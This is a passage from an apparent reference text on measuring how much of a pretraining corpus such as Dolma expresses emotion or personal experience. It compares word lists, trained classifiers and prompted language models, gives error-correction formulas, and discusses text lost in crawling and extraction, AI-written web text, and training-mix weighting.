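The best starting point for estimating how often Dolma's web pages, posts and books describe someone's feelings is the quarter of the sample, about 3.3 million passages, that Johnson and colleagues drew without using the narrative score. The estimate would be the average over only those passages, with each source and topic weighted by its actual share of Dolma. They have not published that calculation.

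## Emotion classifiers and the share of emotional text

NarraDolma's scores measure how central emotion is to passages that mostly tell stories, but not how much of a corpus expresses emotion. To measure that share, an auditor needs a method that works on any text, including shop pages and forum replies. Researchers use lists of emotional words, classifiers trained on human-labelled texts, and language models prompted to label text.

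### Word lists

With a word list, people label words instead of texts, and a program counts the labelled words in each text. LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), from the University of Texas at Austin, turns these counts into scores, including one for positive or negative tone. The NRC Emotion Lexicon, which Saif Mohammad and Peter Turney built from crowd workers' judgements, links about 14,000 English words to eight emotions, such as anger, joy and trust.

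A word can suggest one emotion by itself and a different one, or none, in a sentence. For example, "killer" sounds frightening by itself but not when it describes guacamole. *Mixed Feelings, Single Polarity* (2026) finds that the strongest emotion people associate with an isolated word often differs from the strongest emotion of the same word in use.

Word lists also miss feelings that a writer shows without naming. Keeman (2026), in *AIPsy-Affect*, tested this with 192 short scenes that a clinical psychologist wrote without emotion words, each paired with a neutral version. In one, a father learns that his brother has emptied his daughter's college fund. In the neutral version, the fund has grown by four percent. NRC words made up 6.0% of the emotional scenes and 7.1% of the neutral ones.

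At a rate of 7.1%, a neutral passage of 80 words contains five or six "emotion" words, so an auditor who counted every text with at least one would call almost the whole web emotional. VADER, a word list for positive and negative sentiment, did separate the two versions, but mostly because of words such as "died" and "wrong". It rated the typical scene of rage slightly positive and the typical scene of admiration negative.

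The scenes show that a word count can't measure the share of emotional text without a separate check by human readers. They are a deliberately hard test, though, and most people who write about grief probably do use words like "sad" or "miss".

### Classifiers trained on labelled posts

*GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020) is a dataset of 58,009 Reddit comments labeled for 27 emotions or "neutral". Many later emotion classifiers were trained on it. The 82 raters, all native English speakers in India, marked the emotions they thought the writer expressed. Three raters read each comment, and two more read it if the first three had no label in common.

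At least two raters agreed on a label for 94% of the comments, but at least three agreed for only 31%. They agreed most on gratitude, admiration and amusement, and least on grief and nervousness. A classifier based on the language model BERT reached an average F1 of 46% across all labels, and 64% when Demszky and colleagues grouped the emotions into six broad categories.

The comments differ from web pages in ways that affect any count of emotional text. They are 3 to 30 tokens long, while Dolma's web pages average 664. The researchers also dropped forums where a pilot classifier rated more than 30% of comments neutral, then reduced the number of comments with the most common emotions. Because of these choices, "neutral" accounts for 26% of the labels, and the other 74% is not an estimate of how much of Reddit is emotional. A classifier trained on this mixture will probably overestimate emotion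 in text where it is rarer.

The share of text classified as emotional also depends on the list of emotions. Demszky and colleagues include curiosity, approval and realization, so a question about which drill to buy may count as emotional. An auditor interested in fear, grief or affection would have to exclude these labels.

Newer classifiers are more accurate, at least on text that people chose for its emotion. *SemEval-2025 Task 11* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which more than 200 teams submitted results for texts in over 30 languages. Annotators labelled the emotion that most people would think the speaker felt. In English, the best system reached an average F1 of 82%, against 71% for a standard classifier. The best system combined several large language models, so it would be expensive to run over billions of pages. The best scores in other languages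 ranged from 33% for Emakhuwa, spoken in Mozambique, to 93% for Hindi.

The organisers looked for texts likely to be rich in emotion, such as social media posts and diary entries. F1 also doesn't count the texts that a classifier correctly labels as unemotional. A score of 82% therefore doesn't show how often the system would wrongly detect joy or anger in unemotional text, such as a printer manual.

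Emotion classifiers may be much less accurate on some kinds of text than on others. In *Using millions of emoji occurrences to learn any-domain representations*, Felbo, Mislove and colleagues (2017) used emojis as labels instead of human ratings, training a model to predict which emoji the writer of a tweet had used. They then trained it further on small labelled datasets. It reached an F1 of 61% on tweets about the Olympics and 57% on people's accounts of emotional experiences, but 37% on news headlines. The datasets use different categories, which may explain part of the gap.

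Classifiers are also less accurate when a writer doesn't name the emotion. Keeman ran one trained on GoEmotions over the scenes without emotion words. The classifier gave these scenes higher emotion scores than their neutral versions but identified the right emotion for only 5.2%, compared with 82.5% for texts that contained such words. It might therefore be useful for counting emotional texts, but not for separating grief from anger.

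Some researchers no longer trust a single classifier. *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)* (2026), a large Reddit collection, runs three classifiers over every post and publishes all the scores, so users can see where the classifiers disagree.

### Prompted language models

A prompted model needs no emotion dataset of its own, because the researcher lists the emotions in an instruction and the model picks those that apply. Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this method in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, asking four models about each of 2,000 GoEmotions comments 40 times. The second column of the table compares how often each model and the human raters chose "neutral". The last two columns give the correlation between the model's and the raters' choices, where 1 means they ranked the comments identically.

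| Model | "Neutral" compared with people | Gratitude | Grief |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | −12.2 points | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −3.8 points | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −14.3 points | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-8B | +16.1 points | 0.76 | 0.22 |

Replacing Llama with Qwen would raise the share of the same comments classified as neutral by 30 percentage points. All four models did better on emotions that people usually express with standard words, such as "thanks". The grief figures are less certain because only 23 comments in the sample had that label.

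A smaller classifier trained on GoEmotions came much closer to the human labels than any of the four. The comparison may favour it, since some of the 2,000 comments may have been in its training data. Inoshita and colleagues recommend a trained classifier whenever labelled text of the right kind exists. For a pretraining corpus, someone would first have to label a suitable sample of text.

All four models are small or inexpensive, and larger ones may do better. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (2026) compares three newer models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, on 705 client turns from emotional-support conversations. Each pair of models gave the same emotion label 65% to 70% of the time, with kappas of 0.62 to 0.68. The comparison measures the models' agreement with each other, not with people, and most clients in these conversations have a problem to talk about. It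 is therefore weak evidence of how the models would label ordinary web pages.

Results for news headlines vary widely. *Quantifying Affective Bias in Low-Resource Media* (2025) reports that the model Gemma 3 assigned a negative emotion to 51.82% of 300,000 Bengali headlines, though the researchers had checked the model on only 200 headlines, where its F1 averaged 75%. *Evaluating the Capabilities of Large Language Models for Multi-label Emotion Understanding* (2024) found almost no basic emotions in the headlines of EthioEmo, a dataset in Amharic, Oromo, Somali and Tigrinya. The outlets may differ that much, but the two projects may also have counted different things, since a headline about a fatal fire can describe a frightening event without expressing fear.

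### Errors that depend on the writer

In nearly all of these tests, the correct answer is what a reader thought the writer felt. Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men*, used the writers' own labels instead. On TalkLife, a site for sharing emotional experiences, users tag each post with their mood. The researchers ran three word lists, five trained classifiers and nine language models over 1.7 million posts, and counted an error when a tool rated a post tagged with a positive mood as negative or neutral, or the reverse.

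All three types of tool generally made more errors on men's posts than on women's. In almost half of the tool and mood combinations, the gap was large enough to make women's posts seem over 10% more emotional than equally emotional posts by men. In a separate dataset of 1,001 event descriptions, human readers also chose the wrong emotion more often for men (27.8%) than for women (23.6%).

This matters for corpora because the mix of writers differs between sources. Demszky and colleagues note that Reddit's users are disproportionately young men, so these tools may undercount emotion there more than on a site where most writers are women. Smirnov and colleagues used only TalkLife posts with an emotional tag, so their test can't show how often the tools overcount emotion.

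### A count over RefinedWeb

Apart from NarraDolma, only one published study appears to have applied an emotion classifier across a pretraining corpus. Reichman, Avsian and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion is Not Just a Label*, labelled 10 million randomly chosen pages from RefinedWeb as background to experiments on how a text's tone affects a model's answers. They report that "most web text is neutral or happy", with a long tail of other emotions. They chart the distribution but don't give the percentages in the text.

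Reichman and colleagues' random sample avoids NarraDolma's main problem, but the labels are less reliable. They trained eight models on 323,776 examples from five datasets, including GoEmotions, and combined the models' predictions. The average F1 was 82%, ranging from 66% for disgust to 100% for sarcasm. They measured this on text similar to the training data, which was largely tweets, headlines and Reddit posts. They report no test on web pages, where the models may well label a cheerful product description "happy".

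The method for labelling long pages adds another source of error. It divides each page into overlapping windows of up to 1,024 tokens, labels every window, and gives the page the label of the window where the classifier was most confident. If nine windows of a travel diary are labelled neutral with 95% confidence and one is labelled sad with 99%, the whole page counts as sad. An angry page can also count as neutral if its highest-confidence window is neutral. The result is also a share of pages, not of tokens.

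*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) covers 25.1 million tokens from four sources, but it studies how a language model represents emotion and doesn't report how much of the text is emotional. No published study reports both the share of emotional text in a whole corpus and error rates measured on that corpus.

### An estimate for Reddit comments

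A rough share can be calculated for one source, Reddit, from a study with a different purpose. In *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, Zhang and Zhong (2025) used the language model Qwen3-32B to label each of 300,000 English Reddit comments with one of six emotions or "neutral". After they removed duplicates, very short comments and text that wasn't English, 256,952 remained. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

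| Label | Comments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 121,232 | 47.2% |
| Joy | 45,555 | 17.7% |
| Anger | 40,543 | 15.8% |
| Sadness | 23,094 | 9.0% |
| Disgust | 11,961 | 4.7% |
| Surprise | 7,773 | 3.0% |
| Fear | 6,794 | 2.6% |

By this count, about 53% of the comments express an emotion, but no human checked the labels. If Qwen3-32B overused "neutral" as much as the smaller Qwen did in Inoshita and colleagues' study, the emotional share would be about 69%. If it underused "neutral" as much as Llama did in that study, the share would be about 39%.

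Even an accurate figure for these comments wouldn't apply to Dolma. Zhang and Zhong counted comments, half of which were probably shorter than 30 words, while Dolma's developers dropped comments under 500 characters. Even if 53% of Dolma's Reddit tokens were emotional, they would make up only about 1.5% of the corpus, because Reddit supplies 2.9% of it. Dolma's share of emotional text therefore depends almost entirely on its web pages.

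### Correcting a reported share

To correct a reported share for a classifier's errors, let $p$ be the true share of emotional text, $Se$ the classifier's sensitivity, or recall, and $Sp$ its specificity. The reported share $r$ consists of correct labels and false alarms:

$$r = Se\,p + (1-Sp)(1-p)$$

Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{r + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

Suppose a classifier reports that 8% of a corpus is emotional, and its sensitivity is 0.70. The true share then depends heavily on specificity:

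| Specificity | True share |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10.1% |
| 0.97 | 7.5% |
| 0.95 | 4.6% |
| 0.93 | 1.6% |
| 0.92 | 0% |

At a specificity of 0.92, false alarms alone would produce the reported 8%. At lower specificities, the formula gives a negative share, so at least one of the error rates is wrong for this corpus. Sensitivity matters less here. With specificity at 0.95, raising sensitivity from 0.60 to 0.80 lowers the estimated true share only from 5.5% to 4.0%.

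Specificity has a large effect on the reported share of emotional text because most of the corpus is unemotional. If 95% of the text expresses no emotion, a rise of two percentage points in the false-positive rate adds 1.9 points to the reported share.

For the same reason, an auditor can't reuse the specificity measured in a test on Reddit. The unemotional texts in that test are remarks such as "it's on page four", while those in a web corpus include news reports about murders and advertisements promising that customers will love a sofa. A classifier may mislabel these as emotional far more often. A difference in specificity of two percentage points between the datasets would be unsurprising, and in the example above it changes the answer from 4.6% to 1.6%.

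To estimate a specificity of about 0.95 to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, an auditor needs about 1,800 texts from the corpus itself that people have read and judged unemotional.

### A workable audit

An auditor who plans to read thousands of passages anyway could estimate the share of emotional text directly from them. The auditor would pick token positions at random throughout the corpus and read the 200 or so tokens around each one. Longer pages are then selected more often, in proportion to their length, so the result is a share of tokens.

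Two people would label every passage separately, answering whether the writer expresses an emotion of their own and whether the passage conveys the emotion of anyone else, real or invented. The daughter's post about the ambulance gets a yes to the first question, and the novel about the widow gets a yes only to the second. GoEmotions covers only the writer's emotion, and NarraDolma combines the two. A third question, about whether the writer describes their own life, would measure personal text with little extra work. The labelers can judge only what the text expresses, not whether the writer felt it.

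Annotators shouldn't see a model's answer first. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators agreed with a language model's labels 70% to 80% of the time when they could see them, and slightly less often when they couldn't. The test covered only 40 text fragments. Working without the labels took about 50% longer, so the researchers went back to showing them. For an audit, the extra time is worth it because seeing the model's answers could hide the errors the auditor wants to measure.

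The auditor should also divide the sample by format, since diaries and product pages are likely to differ greatly. WebOrganizer's classifier can do this. Its mistakes don't bias the total, because the calculation needs only the share of tokens that the classifier assigns to each group, which the auditor can count exactly. If group $h$ holds a share $W_h$ of the tokens and $\hat p_h$ of its $n_h$ sampled passages are emotional, the estimate and its standard error are

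$$\hat p = \sum_h W_h\,\hat p_h, \qquad SE = \sqrt{\sum_h W_h^2\,\frac{\hat p_h(1-\hat p_h)}{n_h}}$$

The next table applies this to 3,000 passages. The token shares come from WebOrganizer's counts before quality filtering, but the emotional shares are invented.

| Formats | Share of tokens | Passages read | Writer expresses emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blogs, comments, reviews, personal "about" pages, Q&A forums | 35.0% | 1,500 | 15% |
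| News, nonfiction, creative writing | 17.5% | 750 | 3% |
| Everything else | 47.5% | 750 | 1% |

The estimate for the whole corpus would be 6.3%, with a 95% interval from about 5.5% to 7.0%. Estimates for single groups are less precise. In the last group, 1% is only seven or eight of the 750 passages, so the true share could be from about 0.5% to 2%.

At one minute per passage, two annotators would need about 100 hours in total to label the sample. GoEmotions is almost 20 times as large, though its comments are much shorter. The auditor could also use the labels to measure a classifier's sensitivity and specificity on this corpus, then run the classifier over all the text and correct its counts for those error rates. This would give estimates for topics or websites that have too few passages in the hand-labelled sample.

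The interval accounts only for sampling error, not for disagreement about what counts as emotional. If the two annotators disagree on 5% of the passages, the share that both call emotional is five percentage points lower than the share that at least one does. That gap is wider than the whole interval, so an auditor should publish both shares.

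## What these audits cannot detect

Two annotators who read 3,000 passages carefully would still judge only the text that reached the corpus, and only what that text shows. They could not count an unpublished love letter or a forum reply that an extraction program dropped. They also could not know that a hotel paid for a glowing review if the review did not say so.

### Text that never enters

Common Crawl collects pages that anyone can open without logging in, so it misses most of the places where people write to someone they know, such as email, text messages, private groups and closed forums for patients. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* says in its methodology that Common Crawl probably underrepresents sites with paywalls or logins, but it doesn't estimate by how much.

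Speech is probably the largest omission. If a person says 10,000 words a day, a city of a million people says about 3.65 trillion words a year, more than Dolma contains. Some speech reaches the web as transcripts, which make up 2.5% of the tokens in WebOrganizer's corpus. But the speakers in most of these transcripts expect an audience, and private conversations, such as a couple's argument about money, are rarely transcribed.

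Deleted posts are missing for a different reason, which is that a crawler can save a post only while it is online. Common Crawl publishes a new crawl roughly once a month. If a crawler visits a page every 30 days, a post that stays up for $d$ days, where $d$ is at most 30, has about a $d/30$ chance of being saved. If a woman writes that she wants to leave her husband and deletes the post a day later, the post has about a 3% chance of entering the archive. If she leaves it up for years, it will probably be saved. The archive therefore favours what people are content to leave in public, and probably misses some of their most emotional writing. None of the audits measured this effect.

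### Text lost in extraction

An archived page's text can be discarded before an auditor sees it. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate that only 58% of the 194.9 billion page captures in 71 Common Crawl snapshots yield at least 500 characters of main text. The other 42% include login screens and menus, but also pages that contain only a short post.

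Extraction programs do especially badly on conversations. *WCXB* (Foley, 2026) compared 13 of them on seven types of web page, scoring each by how well its words matched a reference text for the page. The table gives F1 scores for six of the programs. The last column comes partly from Li and colleagues, who list the extractors used to build the main open corpora.

| Program | Articles (793 pages) | Forum pages (113 pages) | Corpora that use it |
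|---|---|---|---|
| MinerU-HTML | 0.928 | 0.794 | AICC |
| rs-trafilatura | 0.932 | 0.792 | – |
| Resiliparse | 0.871 | 0.758 | DCLM |
| ReaderLM-v2 | 0.880 | 0.589 | – |
| Trafilatura | 0.924 | 0.575 | RefinedWeb, FineWeb, HPLT |
| dom-smoothie | 0.903 | 0.520 | – |

Many programs delete text that a page's code marks as a "comment", because on news sites this is usually reader comments below the article. Forum software often marks each post the same way, so these programs delete the discussion itself.

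Foley wrote rs-trafilatura and tuned it on these pages, so its score is probably too high. This doesn't affect the gap between Resiliparse and Trafilatura, but another test reverses that gap. *AICC* (2025), which introduces MinerU-HTML and a corpus made with it, reports scores of 0.767 for MinerU-HTML, 0.575 for Trafilatura and 0.535 for Resiliparse on forums and question-and-answer pages. The two tests use different pages and different measures of overlap. In both, Trafilatura and Resiliparse do worse on conversations than on the average page, but it is unclear which of the two loses more.

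A count of conversation depends more on recall than on F1, because conversation is lost only when the extractor drops words. Across all page types in Foley's test, recall was 86% for Resiliparse and 79% for Trafilatura, though Resiliparse kept far more menus and other clutter.

If conversation makes up a share $s$ of the text on the original pages, and an extractor keeps a fraction $k_c$ of it and a fraction $k_o$ of everything else, the share that an auditor can measure is

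$$s' = \frac{s\,k_c}{s\,k_c + (1-s)\,k_o}$$

With a true share of 10%, $k_c = 0.5$ and $k_o = 0.9$, the auditor would find 5.8%. Even a perfect register classifier would give the same figure, because the missing posts are not in the corpus. Such losses may explain part of the difference between two earlier results. Comment sections and forums make up 8.3% of WebOrganizer's corpus, whose pages DCLM's developers had extracted with Resiliparse. Discussion makes up 6.5% of HPLT's English text, which the developers extracted with Trafilatura, set to exclude comments. The two schemes also define the category differently, so the effect of extraction alone is unknown.

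The choice of extractor can determine whether most of a website survives. Li and colleagues combined the output of three extractors and looked at websites with at least 50 pages left after filtering. On 26.7% of these sites, at least 60% of the surviving pages came from a single extractor, and on 7.6% of them at least 80% did. A bereavement forum could supply thousands of pages to one corpus and almost none to another built from the same crawl using a different extractor.

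Common Crawl saves what the server sends without running the page's program code, so it would miss text that appears only after a browser runs that code. This affects the text of 23 of the 2,008 pages in Foley's collection, or about 1%. Foley chose the pages for variety, so this figure is not an estimate for the web.

### Sincerity, irony and what writers leave out

An audit that uses only the text cannot detect whether the writer had the experience or feeling it describes. If a hotel guest writes "I cried when we had to leave" and a copywriter who has never been there is paid to write the same sentence, the audit must give both the same label. More annotators or a larger model would not help, because the auditor would need information from outside the page, such as a booking or payment record. The same applies to a ghostwritten memoir, and to a man who disliked a colleague but posts a tribute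 because everyone else in the office has.

Irony is a little easier to recognise, because a reader who knows the writer or has seen the rest of the conversation can often tell whether "I love morning classes" is sincere or a complaint. But building a corpus often removes these clues. Dolma's developers, for example, split Reddit threads into separate posts.

Researchers can measure what readers miss by asking the writers. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 123 social media users in the United States supplied 729 of their own recent posts and labelled the emotions in them, using the 27 emotions and "neutral" from GoEmotions. Six other people then labelled each post. Three shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and three differed in at least two of these. Five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also labelled the posts. The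 table compares each group's labels with the writers' own, averaged over all the categories.

| Readers | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People similar to the writer | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| People different from the writer | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

When the researchers combined each group's labels by majority vote and scored each post separately, the median F1 for the dissimilar readers was zero, which means that on at least half of the posts, their majority labels included none of the emotions the writer had chosen.

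Part of this disagreement comes from the long list of labels. A reader who chooses "joy" where the writer chose "excitement" counts as wrong, though the mistake wouldn't affect a count of emotional posts. But "neutral" was among the labels on which readers and writers agreed least, so they also disagreed about whether a post expressed any emotion. Some writers chose "neutral" for posts whose wording seemed emotional. Others labelled plain statements as emotional. For example, one writer chose love, excitement and optimism for a post that introduced a pet dove named Toki and included a smiley.

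The ratio of precision to recall, which an earlier section used for Persian registers, gives a rough idea of how these errors would affect a count. It is about 1.3 for similar readers, 1.5 for dissimilar readers and 0.8 for the language models. By the writers' standard, both groups of readers would undercount emotions and the models would overcount them. These ratios use averages over very different emotions, so only whether they are above or below 1 means much.

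The writers' labels are also an imperfect standard. Writers could submit posts up to a year old and chose the emotions they thought a post expressed, which may differ from what they felt when they wrote it. The researchers also found some labels that looked careless. More than half of the posts included images, which a text corpus would lack.

Customer-service chats show similar mismatches. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) compared participants' reports of their own emotions with labels from three outside annotators. Among messages that the writer had marked as annoyed or an annotator had marked as neutral, 11.7% had both labels. A customer can be annoyed and still write politely, and a count based on readers' labels would miss that annoyance.

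Readers may also miss a feeling because they don't know the conventions for expressing it. A man might write of his mother's funeral that the rain held off and there were enough sandwiches. People from his village may recognise grief in that sentence, while others see only practical details. It would get the lowest emotion score on NarraDolma's scale. In the study by Li, Zhou and colleagues, readers similar to the writers had a small advantage, which suggests that such knowledge matters. All the writers in that study lived in the United States, and the gap could be wider between countries. The raters for GoEmotions, for example, all lived in India, while Reddit's users come from many countries.

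### Machine-written personal text

Anyone can now have a chatbot write a first-person blog post about an invented first year of motherhood. WebOrganizer's classifier would presumably label the post a personal blog, since the definition of that category doesn't depend on whether the events happened.

The clearest measurement of machine-written personal text comes from admissions essays, outside the web. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) examines 7,462 applications to a public policy master's programme in the United States. The essays cover applicants' backgrounds, motives and plans, and since 2023 applicants have had to declare that they did not use generative AI. In 2025, 56% of applicants submitted at least one essay that the detector GPTZero confidently classified as AI-written. GPTZero flagged almost none of the essays from before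 ChatGPT's release, so false positives can't explain much of the result. Applicants have more reason to seek help than diarists do, so the rate for blogs may be far lower.

Human readers do not reliably identify AI-written text. Admissions officers rated how likely essays were to be AI-written, and their ratings had an AUC of 0.70. Given a random AI-written essay and a random human-written one, they would rate the AI-written essay as more suspicious about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The labels used to score the officers came from GPTZero, so its mistakes also affect this figure.

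Recent estimates of how much text on the web as a whole comes from AI differ widely. In the Pew study, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran the Open Pangram detector on 10,000 English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots. Visokay and colleagues ran the same detector on 5.1 million pages in all languages, added a second detector for pages with English text, and corrected the counts for errors. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) studied new websites in the Internet Archive in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*. All three studies count AI-edited text as well as AI-written text.

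| Study | Text | Share with AI writing |
|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages, July 2026 crawl | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | The same crawl, only pages dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages, August 2026 crawl | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages, August 2026 crawl | 32.8% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites, mid-2025 | About 35% |

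A crawl contains many old pages, so it is unsurprising that the share is lower there than among new pages. Pew's 35% figure covers only pages with a publication date, which made up just 10% to 15% of each sample.

The gap between 10% and 32.8% for English pages in almost the same month is harder to explain. Open Pangram flagged about 1% of the Pew pages from before ChatGPT, which suggests a specificity of 0.99. In Visokay and colleagues' tests, it caught 72% of fully AI-written English texts from one large benchmark. With those two rates, the correction formula from the previous section turns Pew's 10% into

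$$p = \frac{0.10 + 0.99 - 1}{0.72 + 0.99 - 1} \approx 12.7\%$$

The detector would have to catch only 28% of AI-written pages to account for the difference between 10% and 32.8%. At Pew's stricter settings, it may well catch fewer than 72%. Visokay and colleagues also dropped pages with less than 500 characters of main text, whereas the Pew researchers ran the detector on the whole body text, where menus may hide the signs of AI writing. Nobody has yet shown how much each difference contributes.

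Visokay and colleagues' correction is the more careful of the two approaches, and it shows that a detector's benchmark results can be badly misleading. They set Open Pangram's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of human-written benchmark texts. On crawled pages from before 2022, when almost no web text came from language models, the detector flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mix English with another language. The researchers could measure these false alarms only because they had a period with almost no AI text, whereas an auditor of emotion has no period with almost no emotional text.

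Their estimates of how much AI-written text the detector misses are less reliable. Much of the benchmark text comes from 2023-era models, and the detector caught only 36% of the AI-written texts in languages other than English. The corrected shares are too high if the detector catches text from current models more easily than the benchmark text, and too low if it catches it less easily.

Personal websites may be among those with more AI writing. In August 2026, an estimated 27.5% of pages on the least-linked sites contained AI writing, compared with 11.6% on the most-linked. The least-linked group includes personal sites, but also the sites of roofing contractors and dog-walking services, and Visokay and colleagues did not separate them. None of these studies combines an AI detector with register labels, so the AI-written share of personal blogs is unknown.

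The Reddit data are older but cover personal text more closely. *Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) ran an AI-text detector over 9 million comments posted in 51 subreddits between 2022 and 2024, flagging only those it classified as AI-generated with at least 99% confidence. The monthly share of flagged comments peaked at 8.46% in r/teenagers and 7.69% in a men's fashion forum, while r/SuicideWatch and r/mentalhealth had very few flagged comments. People in distress may prefer to use their own words, or may expect readers there to object to a chatbot's.

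The strict threshold probably caused the detector to miss many AI-generated comments. But the researchers describe AI use in r/teenagers as consistently high throughout the study, which began almost eleven months before ChatGPT's release, so some of the flagged comments may be human writing that the detector misclassified. The study also covers only comments of at least 250 tokens, about a quarter of those collected, so it provides little evidence about short replies.

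AI writing also affects counts of emotion. According to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*, Dolezal and colleagues found that the spread of AI text correlated with more positive language on the web. An emotion classifier would then label more pages in a new crawl as happy, even if writers had not become happier.

These problems barely affect the older audits, because C4 dates from 2019, Dolma's web pages end in 2023, and Visokay and colleagues estimate that AI writing was rare until then. But WebOrganizer's 22.9% share of personal blogs comes from older crawls, and an auditor can't assume that the same share of a 2026 crawl would contain as much personal writing, since some of the newer blogs would have no human author.

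### Corpora that nobody outside can read

Every audit in this reference depends on developers letting outsiders download their text, and the companies behind the leading models usually don't. Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3, which is more specific than most, gives the pretraining mix as roughly 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text. A diary in English would presumably count as general knowledge, along with news reports and shop pages, but the report gives no separate figure for any of these.

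Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that release general-purpose models there to publish a summary of the training content, though they have until August 2027 for models that were already on the market. In the European Commission's template, companies give the amount of text within very broad ranges, list the main datasets, and state whether they used their customers' data or synthetic text. They also describe in general terms the types of text, such as fiction or social media comments, but don't have to give the share of each. The developers of Apertus, the open Swiss model, published such a summary.

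For text it crawled itself, a company filling in the template names the top 10% of websites by amount of content, and small companies give a shorter list. In C4, the top 10% would be about 1.6 million sites, so even Simon Willison's blog, at rank 106,649, would appear. The list would show whether a company had collected from particular blogging hosts or forums, but not how many tokens came from each site or what fraction of each site's text is personal. Outsiders therefore couldn't calculate the share of text in each register. The auditors of C4 couldn't either, although they had more information.

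### Share of a corpus and influence on a model

Even an exact share of personal text would not measure how much a model learns from it. Developers repeat and reweight text when they turn a pool into a training mix. If register $c$ has $N_c$ tokens and the model trains on them $n_c$ times on average, the register's share of training is

$$e_c = \frac{n_c N_c}{\sum_k n_k N_k}$$

If diaries make up 5% of a corpus and a developer uses them four times and everything else once, diaries make up 20/115, or about 17%, of the training text. Repeated text can be nearly as useful as new text. Myntti and colleagues cite experiments on models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, in which using the same data up to four times made little difference compared with using new data. They relied on this result when they trained their own model of spoken language, making 3.1 passes over its 32 billion tokens. With many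 more repetitions, a register's share of training would keep rising, but the model would learn less from each pass.

Tokens also differ in how much a model can learn from them. During training, a model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and its error is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave the token that actually follows. If the model has been trained on a cookie notice thousands of times and gives its next token a probability of 0.99, the error is 0.01. If it gives the next token of a diary a probability of 0.05, the error is 3.0. The diary token will usually change the model's parameters much more. But a high error doesn't guarantee useful learning. Random serial numbers on a shop page are also hard to predict, and the model can learn nothing general from them.

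Test scores varied widely in the register experiments by Myntti and colleagues, which suggests that a model can learn different amounts from equal amounts of text.

Later training complicates the comparison further. The questions that Olmo 3's developers made from Reddit threads total about 5.9 billion tokens, roughly 0.1% of the 5.9 trillion in the first stage. But the model is trained on them late in training, when developers add material they want to have a strong effect. After that, developers usually train a model on example conversations and reward the answers they prefer. These stages use far less text than pretraining, but they largely determine how a chatbot replies to someone who says her father has had a stroke.

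None of the audits directly tested whether the amount of personal text in pretraining changes how a model responds to people describing their own lives. A direct test would train several pairs of models that differ only in how much personal text they saw in pretraining, put them all through the same later training stages, and compare their responses. Myntti and colleagues tested their models straight after pretraining, without those later stages.
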